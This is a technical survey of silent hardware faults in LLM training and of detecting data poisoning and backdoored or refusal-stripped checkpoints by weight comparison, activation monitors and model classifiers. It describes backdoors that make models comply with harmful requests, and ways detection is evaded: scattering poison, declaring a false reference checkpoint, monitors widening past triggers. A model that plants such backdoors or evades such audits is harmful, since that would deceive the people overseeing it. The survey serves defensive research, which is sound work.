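Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes protect numbers stored in memory, but they don't check whether a processor has multiplied two numbers correctly. When many processors train a model together, they average their gradients, so one processor's error can reach every copy of the model. Google estimated that silent data corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

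In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after failed tests. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

Error rates varied greatly between machines. In one test of the calculations inside attention and the other main layers, three machines made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Errors also came in bursts, and one machine trained correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift from the healthy copy.

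The errors had little effect on the gradient as a whole. When Ma and colleagues reset the weights to the correct values after every step, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's norm. If an error of that size points in a direction unrelated to the true gradient, it raises the norm by about 0.13%. In the earlier example, the norm's ordinary standard deviation was 25% of its mean, so no z-score monitor would detect the increase.

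Without the resets, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, yet all 15 loss curves looked the same as the healthy machine's. The drift is not always harmful, since a model can work well with different weights. On three question-answering tasks, most models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one fine-tuned on the healthy machine. But on one faulty machine the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model's accuracy on one task was zero, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

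Production records also show that these errors are rarely visible. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector found 18 incidents at ByteDance in 35 million hours of processor time, which would be about one every eight days on 10,000 processors. Only three caused an obvious training failure.

### Detecting a corrupted step

To test detectors, researchers usually create the faults themselves. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) intercepted multiplication instructions on a graphics processor. They flipped a bit in one input, let the instruction run, and restored the input. Only flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect. Faults were most harmful in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradient.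 Some raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

An infinite gradient norm caused a less obvious problem. Clipping divides the gradient by its norm, which set every finite part to zero. The optimizer then updated the weights using only information stored from earlier gradients, so the batch had no influence.

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector watches for sudden changes in the size of the weight update. At each step it computes the root-mean-square update for each group of weights and takes the largest, R. It flags the step if

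|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.05, the researchers' choice, an increase of 1 in the gradient norm puts the limit at 20 times the usual change in R. An increase of 0.01 raises the limit to 200 times, and an increase of 100 lowers it to twice. The detector also flags any gradient norm that is not a finite number.

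The software then recomputes the flagged step. A healthy machine should get the same answer, while an intermittent fault will probably not repeat exactly. Raising α catches more faults but causes more unnecessary recomputation. The final tests used 10,000 training steps, and a fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults and recomputation |
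|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. But the test used the two types of backward-pass calculation where faults do the most damage, and chose bits with a large effect. The researchers also switched the fault off during recomputation, so they did not test a machine that makes errors both the first time and when it recomputes.

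*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the faults with the largest immediate effect on the loss were not the most harmful. Errors in queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention scores, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Most other errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded.

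The software therefore uses two checks. It computes queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much selected layers change the size of the data and looks for a processor whose measurements differ from the others'. If either check fails, it repeats the step.

In the backward pass, it makes errors less harmful instead of detecting them. Small gradients have many zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping a zero to a one makes the gradient larger. Multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ moves the gradients into a range where more flips make them smaller, and the software divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. For example, flipping one particular exponent bit multiplies a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ by 65,536, but flipping the same bit after scaling divides the gradient by 65,536.

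Xia and colleagues injected about one fault per step while training two small models, flipping four bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values. The table gives the share of forward-pass faults that the checks caught.

| Values corrupted by each fault | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All faults | 71% | 63% |

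The checks caught every fault in the queries and keys. Many of the faults they missed were in the attention scores and weights, which the software does not compute twice. The checks raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

In the Llama test with 10 corrupted values, faults raised the final loss by 0.017. A detector that looked only for loss spikes made no difference. Altenbernd and colleagues' method reduced the increase to 0.011, and the new system removed it almost completely. Altenbernd and colleagues' method had an overhead of about 12% in this test, far more than in its own paper, so the version tested may not be equivalent to the original.

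A more reliable approach is to check calculations exactly. Training software often computes the same intermediate results twice to save memory, and Lei and colleagues compare the two results. They also check some matrix multiplications with high-precision checksums and repeat any that look suspicious. In a test on eight machines known to be faulty, their system found faults in all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found faults in only two. The system slowed production training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of the multiplications.

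### Telling the causes apart

Rerunning the same training steps is often more informative than studying the shape of a loss spike. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes ten runs at ByteDance that started from the same checkpoint. Some had loss spikes, at different steps, and others had none. This inconsistency led engineers to a faulty processor. Ordinary training software has small random variations, so a difference between two runs is clear evidence of a fault only if the software is deterministic, meaning that healthy machines always produce identical results. At ByteDance, making the software deterministic had no measurable effect on training speed.

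| Check | Bad data | Faulty hardware | Unstable optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the steps exactly on other machines | Same spike | Different result | Same spike |
| Restart from before the spike with different batches | No spike, if the new batches are sound | Spikes at unpredictable steps while the faulty machine stays in use | Spike often returns later |
| Look at the largest attention score | Between about 1,800 and 4,000 in the noise experiments | Abrupt jump, if the fault affects attention | Above about 4,000 in the learning-rate experiments |

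The first check identifies hardware faults well. If other machines reproduce the original numbers exactly, the hardware was working correctly during those steps, although the checkpoint could still contain an earlier error. Separating bad data from unstable optimization is harder, because a spike may need both an unusual batch and a vulnerable model. None of these checks can show whether someone altered the data on purpose. Altered training code would also produce the same spike on every machine.

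### Text that is too easy to cause a spike

Poisoning may not cause a loss spike. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with 250 documents averaging about 1,700 tokens each. One such document would make up 0.0017% of a batch of 100 million tokens, like those used for Trinity Large. Even if its loss were 10 higher per token than ordinary text, it would raise the batch's average loss by only 0.00017. The smallest share of noise that made Zhang and colleagues' models diverge was 5%, about 30,000 times the poisoned share of Souly and colleagues' largest training set.

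Poison that made up more of the batch would not necessarily be easier to see, because a model can learn repetitive text quickly. The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. As the model learns the token and p rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.01 and the gradient shrinks from −0.9 to −0.01. Poison that always teaches the same response to the same trigger could therefore soon affect the loss and the gradient norm less than ordinary text does.

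Text that is easy to predict can even lower the loss. The Mellum2 team's sorting method put duplicates at about the same position in each of 16 data files, and the loss dipped 16 times in every phase of training. OLMo-core's monitor would ignore these dips because it counts only upward jumps. A monitor that also flagged sudden drops might catch a large block of repetitive poison, but an attacker could avoid detection by scattering the documents. Scoring the gradient of each example separately, as Zhao and colleagues did for fine-tuning, avoids averaging the poison with the rest of the batch.

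## Can a tampered checkpoint be recognised by comparing it with a trusted one?

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so poisoned data has to change them even if it causes no spike during training. A developer who has a trusted checkpoint from before the change can compare the suspect checkpoint with it. In the two main tests of this approach, it caught about nine in ten altered checkpoints. But honest training changes the weights too, so the developer has to know what a normal change looks like. The trusted checkpoint also has to be free of tampering.

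### Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights too

A difference from the trusted checkpoint does not by itself show tampering, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights. In *TopoTuner* (2026), fine-tuning three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each on school-level maths problems changed between 15% and 31% of the weights by more than one millionth. The location of a change may not reveal tampering either. *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a working paper on face recognition, discusses an attack that edits only a network's final layer. Contractors who adapt such networks often retrain that same layer, so the edit looks like their normal work.

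The size of the change from a trusted checkpoint says little about tampering on its own. *SilentCall*, which planted backdoors in models that use software tools, used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of values in each weight matrix had moved from the base model. It took the largest result as the model's drift, and measured the same drift in a model fine-tuned with the same recipe on clean data only.

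| Model | Drift after clean fine-tuning | Drift after poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

The poisoned model drifted further than the clean one at both sizes. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model drifted four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single threshold would separate clean models from poisoned ones. An auditor therefore has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, which the publisher may have described wrongly. The team did not test how closely the recipes must match for the comparison to work.

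The rank of a change, meaning the number of independent directions it uses, also needs a baseline for comparison. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tune had 97% of the maximum rank, while the difference between two randomly initialised models, which is pure noise, had 99.6%. A high rank therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was changed extensively, although a small, targeted edit might be expected to use fewer directions than general retraining.

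### MIST: learning what a clean update looks like

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, build a reference profile by simulating clean updates. Their method, MIST, is for a team that trained an image classifier on trusted data and later fine-tunes it on new data that nobody has fully checked. It works as follows:

1. Split the trusted data into two random halves, train a new model on one half, and fine-tune it on the other. This imitates a clean update.
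2. Run the model from before the update and the one from after it on a clean test set. For each class, take the images that the model assigns to it, collect the values computed in the last convolutional layer, rescale them to between −1 and 1, and draw a histogram.
3. Measure how far each class's histogram moved, using the straight-line distance between the two lists of bar heights.
4. Repeat this 15 times, which gives a table with 15 rows and one column per class.
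5. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix of the rows, and apply shrinkage, which pulls the matrix toward a simpler one so that it is stable and can be inverted.
6. Measure the same distances for the real update and flag it if its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ is above the 99.9% point of the chi-squared distribution.

For example, if a histogram's four bars change from 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, the distance in step 3 is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Histograms suit this purpose because the overall distribution of values within a layer is more stable between training runs than the values of individual neurons, which differ a great deal even when the models are equally accurate.

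Suppose a model has two classes, and clean updates move each histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and no correlation. An update that moves them by 0.12 and 0.20 scores 1² + 5² = 26 and is flagged, because the limit for two features is 13.8. The score counts deviations in both directions, so an update that moves each histogram by only 0.02 scores 4² + 4² = 32 and is also flagged, although it has hardly changed the model. The simulated updates add as much new data as the model was first trained on, so a team whose real updates are much smaller could get false alarms unless it simulates updates of a similar size.

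The method uses no examples of the trigger, so it works only if the backdoor also changes how the model processes clean images. The experiments tested whether it does.

### How often MIST was right

Pasini and colleagues used ResNet18, a fairly small image network, and four datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA (faces). They planted backdoors with eight published attacks, whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to a slight warping of the image. For each dataset, they tested ten clean updates and ten poisoned updates per attack. They then repeated the test on models that had gone through one more clean update, without recomputing the reference profile.

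| Dataset | Poisoned updates caught | Clean updates flagged | Accuracy | Caught after a further clean update | Flagged after a further clean update | Accuracy after a further clean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 0.93 |
| SVHN | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 0.88 |
| GTSRB | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 0.90 |
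| CelebA | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 0.86 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 0.85 |

The average accuracy in the first test was 0.95. Accuracy gives clean and poisoned models equal weight here, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.50. On CelebA, MIST's accuracy was 0.86, and it missed 23 of the 80 poisoned updates. Faces vary more than traffic signs, and Pasini and colleagues suggest this makes both training and poisoning less regular. MIST missed 10 of 40 cases of the hardest attack to detect, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image.

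MIST flagged none of the 40 clean updates in the first test, but with so few updates, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. After one more clean update, MIST flagged 6 of 40 clean updates (15%), and average accuracy fell to 0.89. It also caught 297 of the 320 poisoned updates, up from 286. Both increases probably occurred because the extra update had moved every model further from the original reference, so clean and poisoned models alike scored higher while the limit stayed the same.

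The best of three rival detectors, FeatuRE, had an average accuracy of 0.75. The rivals try to reconstruct a trigger from the suspect model without using a trusted predecessor. This is a harder task, so part of MIST's lead comes from having more information. On CelebA, FeatuRE caught 63 of the 80 poisoned models, more than MIST did, but it also flagged 4 of the 10 clean ones.

All the clean updates used data of the same kind as the original. The experiments therefore don't show how MIST would respond to an innocent change in the data, such as photographs from a new type of camera.

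### Why this is costly for a large model

MIST requires the trusted original training data, a clean test set and a small trusted sample of the new data. Each simulated update uses both halves of the original data, so running 15 takes about as much compute as training the model 15 times. That is practical for a small image network. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the simulations would have to process about 255 trillion tokens before MIST could check a single real update.

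Someone who downloads a published language model usually can't do this, because they don't have the training data. The method also makes a separate histogram for each class, and a language model has no short list of classes. The nearest equivalent would be the tens of thousands of tokens it can produce at each step.

One way to reduce compute is to start every simulated update from the trusted checkpoint, so that only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Another is to examine the weight difference directly.

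### Finding the main directions of a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method of this second kind, called WeightWatch, for language models. It needs the fine-tuned model and its base model, but none of the training data. For a weight matrix W, it starts from the difference

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

and splits it into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

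ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a singular value σ that gives the strength of the change. When the activations entering the matrix match v₁, the fine-tuned model adds a component in the direction u₁, proportional to σ₁, that the base model would not have added.

A backdoor may be among them because training on the same input many times produces one strong part. Each gradient step on that input changes the matrix by a single part of this form, with the input as its v, so the changes add up instead of spreading over many parts. Unlike varied ordinary text, a trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned examples comes close to this case.

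In each layer, WeightWatch analyses the two matrices through which the layer writes its results, and keeps the top 20 output directions of each. It then runs the fine-tuned model on normal conversations and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It records the highest and lowest value for each direction, and flags any later conversation that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

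This rule's false-positive rate can be estimated without assuming a bell curve. If n conversations are all of the same kind, the last one is as likely as any other to have the highest value in a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd conversation tends to set new highs or lows in many directions.

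Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups, all in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In each, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Five set-ups used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that can change each weight matrix in only a few directions.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered conversations flagged | Normal conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
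| LoRA, five set-ups | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, three set-ups | 93–100% | About 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one set-up | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The weak result came from a backdoor with several alternative triggers, including "2024" and "OpenAI". Both occur in ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges probably already included the model's reaction to them. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test with rarer trigger words. The monitor then flagged 53% of the triggered prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27%. The share flagged after the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain just part of the problem.

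The same thing can happen while the monitor is running. After the monitor flags a conversation, it widens the range to include that conversation, so the next use of the same trigger may pass. An operator would have to exclude flagged conversations from the update, just as a team monitoring data batches has to exclude faulty days from its history.

WeightWatch tests individual conversations, not the checkpoint itself, so it has nothing to flag if nobody uses the trigger. For audits before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million stored conversations through three popular models and had another language model describe the ones with the most extreme values. This revealed several things the models had learned in fine-tuning, including how to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But the method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the stored conversations, which are unlikely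 to include a secret trigger.

### Which clean models make a fair comparison?

The directions can also be examined without any conversations. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate each direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For a model backdoored to bring up whales, a good translation lists "whale" near the top. They tested five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten. They chose those words in advance to score the methods, but a real auditor would have to spot a suspicious word without knowing what to look for.

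Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes failed this check. The first was that words about refusing had seemed to reveal a backdoor that switched refusals off. The second was a method for finding the trigger, which had ranked it first or second in several backdoored models but ranked it just as high in a control that had learned to ignore it. The method had found text that the model had learned to recognise, which need not be a sign of a backdoor.

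Most other tests have not used controls like this. In *SilentCall*, the clean models learned only from conversations dated before 2026, while the poisoned models also learned from conversations dated 2026, the trigger year. Some of the extra drift could therefore come from the additional conversations themselves. The team ruled out longer training as the cause by comparing models after the same number of steps. MIST's clean updates contained no images with a trigger pattern and a correct label, so its experiments can't separate the effect of a backdoor from that of unfamiliar images.

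Comparing a checkpoint with a single clean model is also not enough. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the measurement picked up therefore came from the base model and would appear after fine-tuning for any purpose.

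Khilar's remedy is to score every token against several clean fine-tunes of the same base:

z = (token's score in the suspect − its average in clean comparisons) / its standard deviation in clean comparisons

Five clean fine-tunes are enough, because comparing every pair gives ten clean differences. Suppose the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect checkpoint and "ledger" scores 2.0. If clean comparisons average 8.8 for "the" and 1.0 for "ledger", with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the z-scores are 0.5 and 10, so "ledger" ranks first even though "the" has the higher raw score.

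The method ranked a word from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, without running the suspect model. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method returned "ledger" as its top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. The models had fewer than 400 million parameters and had learned an artificial task about capital cities, so the method may not work as well on large models. Khilar also found that resetting all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so those weights contained a trace of the trigger but were not what made the backdoor work.

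The clean models should also cover different training recipes. Without correction, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models because the overall size of their weight changes differed from the reference. Rescaling every weight difference to the same typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor.

### An audit for models that no longer refuse

Some people modify open models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then publish the modified checkpoints. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests whether a platform could recognise them by comparing them with the originals. Its audit combines a signal from activations with one from weights.

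The activation signal measures how differently a model reacts to harmful and harmless requests. The auditor runs 500 matched pairs of requests through the trusted model and, in each middle layer, finds the direction that separates the average harmful request from the average harmless one. The gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction. The signal is

ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the trusted model

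which is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls toward 0 as it disappears. Dividing by the trusted model's gap makes the signal comparable between models whose activations differ in scale.

The weight signal comes from the same decomposition that WeightWatch uses. It is the share of the weight difference that lies in its strongest direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

averaged over the matrices in the middle layers. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/103, or 0.97, while four equal values give 0.25. The usual ways of removing refusal are narrow edits, so they produce a high E₁.

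ρ and E₁ each miss cases that the other detects. ρ measures only one direction, but some tools remove refusal along several at once. In models that reason in writing before they answer, the choice to refuse may also occur during that reasoning, after the point where ρ is measured. E₁ usually stays high in both cases. But it also rises for harmless narrow edits and for edits that make a model refuse more. ρ can help tell these cases apart.

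To combine the signals, Hurtado expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its average over a set of reference checkpoints, and adds them:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The minus sign makes the score rise as ρ falls, because a low ρ is suspicious. Suppose ρ averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and E₁ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A checkpoint with ρ = 0.1 and E₁ = 0.9 scores 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. A harmless but narrow edit with ρ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.9 scores −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. A broad fine-tune with ρ = 1.0 and E₁ = 0.3 scores −0.75 − 1.0 = −1.75.

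The evaluation used 57 public checkpoints without working refusals and 37 with benign changes. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from versions of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek's models. To estimate how well the audit would work on an unfamiliar family, Hurtado left one family's checkpoints out when setting the threshold, then tested the threshold on those checkpoints.

| Signal | AUROC, all checkpoints | Altered checkpoints caught, unseen family | Benign checkpoints flagged, unseen family |
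|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap, ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight signal, E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The false-positive rate of 11% (4 of the 37 benign checkpoints) has a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. If 100 of 10,000 uploads had lost their refusals, the audit would catch about 90 of them and raise about 1,090 false alarms, so one flag in 13 would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to human review rather than automatic rejection.

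The false-alarm rate depends on which benign checkpoints are tested. With one threshold set on all the families together, the audit flagged 3 of 26 ordinary fine-tunes and 2 of 9 merges, which combine the weights of several models. The benign set contained no models trained to refuse more reliably, but in a separate check, a model with restored refusals got the maximum E₁ of 1.0. A platform that hosts many such models could therefore see more false alarms.

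A language model labelled checkpoints as altered or unaltered by judging their answers to harmful requests. The experiment therefore can't show that the audit finds alterations that testing the checkpoints' answers would miss. A backdoor would be harder to detect, because a backdoored model refuses harmful requests as usual until someone uses the trigger.

Like the other comparisons, this audit can fail against an attacker who knows what it measures and trains the checkpoint to pass.

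### Why a false reference voids the result

All these methods measure a difference from a reference, so their results depend on the reference being trustworthy. Most simply, an uploader can name a copy of the altered checkpoint as the original. The weight difference is then zero and ρ is exactly 1, whatever the model does. Hurtado also tried using a different model that had lost its refusals as the declared reference. The audit passed both of the altered checkpoints tested this way, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73.

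Choosing the wrong reference model by mistake does less damage. Hurtado compared an altered chat model with the base model from before chat training, instead of with the original chat model. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the altered model. The base model did not contain the alteration, so the alteration still showed up in the difference.

If the base model already contains a backdoor, WeightWatch subtracts it along with everything else the two models share, so the comparison can't reveal it. The reference therefore has to be attested, meaning that someone other than the uploader vouches for its origin, for example through the publisher's signature.

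A team that updates its own model repeatedly has a similar problem. If it uses each accepted update as the reference for the next, a backdoor that gets past one check becomes part of the baseline for later checks. Comparing each update with the original checkpoint avoids this, but the difference then includes every legitimate update since. One extra clean update raised MIST's false alarms from 0 to 6 in 40.

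## Can a checkpoint be judged without a trusted predecessor?

A checkpoint can sometimes be judged without a trusted predecessor if the detector has learned from similar models and attacks. People who download a checkpoint often have no attested earlier version to compare it with. An engineer can instead train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart by their weights. These classifiers are often nearly perfect on models made in the same way as their training examples, but they sometimes do no better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

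### Training a classifier on models

The engineer trains or collects the labelled models and computes the same statistics from each one's weights. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which values are associated with a backdoor and estimates the probability that a new model has one. This doesn't require running the new model or guessing its trigger.

The Mahalanobis distance doesn't require examples of tampered checkpoints, because it measures only how far a checkpoint is from normal ones. A classifier trained on clean and tampered checkpoints can detect a small difference that the distance would miss among larger, harmless differences, but it learns only the differences produced by the attacks in its training data.

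Reese and colleagues list the statistics that one team computed in TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors. Some describe the distribution of individual weights, such as the mean, variance and kurtosis. Norms measure the overall size of a weight matrix, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The stable rank, which is the inverse of E₁ in Hurtado's audit, summarises the singular values in one number:

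stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.03, while one with four singular values of 5.07 has a stable rank of 4. Both have a Frobenius norm of about 10.1, so the norm cannot distinguish them. A backdoor that added one strong direction to a layer would lower that layer's stable rank.

### Why the order of neurons should not matter

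The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such equivalent arrangements. Similar neurons usually end up in different positions in two networks trained from different random starting weights, and an attacker can also shuffle a network's neurons without changing its outputs.

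A classifier that compared the weight in row 3, column 7 across models would therefore be comparing unrelated things. Means, norms and singular values avoid this problem because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix leaves them unchanged. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which software has to flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening it give different singular values.

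Another TrojAI team used the raw weights as features but sorted them by size within each layer. The table shows the AUROC with and without sorting.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Typically pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
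| Vision transformer, street scenes | Typically pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped when the models had started from random weights. It hurt in the last two rows, probably because fine-tuning from shared weights leaves most neurons where they were, and sorting discards the useful information in their positions.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI ran as a series of contests. NIST built sets of clean and backdoored models, released some for teams to learn from, and tested the teams' detectors on others that it kept on its own servers. These are the results for the team that used weight statistics:

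| Round | Type of model | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Cross-entropy measures how good the predicted probabilities are, and lower is better. A detector that assigned 50% to every model would score 0.69. In round 18 the detector scored worse than that because it assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for some models. Its ranking was still better than chance, but a user would have done better to assume 50% for every model than to take its probabilities at face value.

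The two weak rounds had different types of model. The same approach had scored 0.99 in both earlier malware rounds, so success on one set of models did not guarantee success on the next, even for the same task. In the object detection round, the best competing method reached an AUROC of 0.93, which shows that the backdoors were detectable and that this team's weight statistics missed much of the evidence.

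Reese and colleagues show that detection also got worse as models grew, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, while a large network has enough spare capacity that many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. Spare capacity may not be the whole explanation, because a larger model also yields more statistics, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to learn from.

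They call large language models a "security crisis" and conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and require too much computation, because these models have a huge number of possible inputs and their triggers can be subtler, such as abstract concepts. As models grew, the more successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, though it takes far more computation than reading the weights.

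### Looking for an odd class in a single model

A simpler test needs no collection of models, at least in principle. The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the features from the previous layer by the weights in that row and adds the results, plus a constant called the bias. The test, which Reese and colleagues describe, sums the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q test for a single outlier:

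Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

Suppose the sums for nine of ten classes range from 0.8 to 1.3, and the tenth class has a sum of 3.3. Then Q is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. For ten values from a bell curve, a Q above 0.57 occurs by chance at most about 1% of the time, so the tenth class would look suspicious.

The test works only if the features entering the final layer are never negative. During training, each poisoned example changes the target class's row by

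η(1 − p)f

where f is the example's features, p is the probability that the model gives to the target class, and η is the learning rate. Many networks end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every entry of f is then zero or positive, so a poisoned example can only raise the target row's weights. Normal examples of the class raise them too, but poisoned examples come from many classes and so raise the weights on a much wider range of features. If features can be negative, some weights fall while others rise, and the sum may not stand out. The backdoor must also send every triggered image to the same class. If each class had a different target, many rows would change at once and there would be no single outlier.

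*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested this approach on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. Even with a threshold tuned for each combination of dataset and architecture, the approach caught only 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones. It caught every backdoored GoogLeNet model on two datasets but failed on vision transformers, whose final features can be negative. Some backdoors raised the target class's bias instead of its weights, and others changed the shape of the weights' distribution more than its average.

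#### Combining many indicators

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, uses up to 62 indicators from the final layer. For each class, these include the average and norm of its row of weights, its bias, the row's similarity to other rows, and how far each value lies from those of the other classes. The detector averages the chosen indicators into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. This takes about a millisecond per model.

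It caught 97.2% of the backdoored models in the same benchmark and flagged 2 of the 210 clean ones, or 0.95%. On a larger benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it again caught 97.2% but flagged 16 clean models, or 4.2%. The paper's abstract gives the lower false-positive rate, which is based on only two false alarms.

The detector examines one model at a time, but setting it up took another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with the same architectures, datasets and attacks. With settings based on only a random half of the attacks, it still caught 88% to 100% of the backdoored models on each dataset.

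Yu and colleagues also tested the method without any set-up models. They mixed three backdoored models into each group of clean models with the same architecture and training data, then looked for outliers. This caught 51 of 54 backdoored models with no false alarms. Most groups contained more than 20 clean models trained with the same recipe, which a public hub would rarely have.

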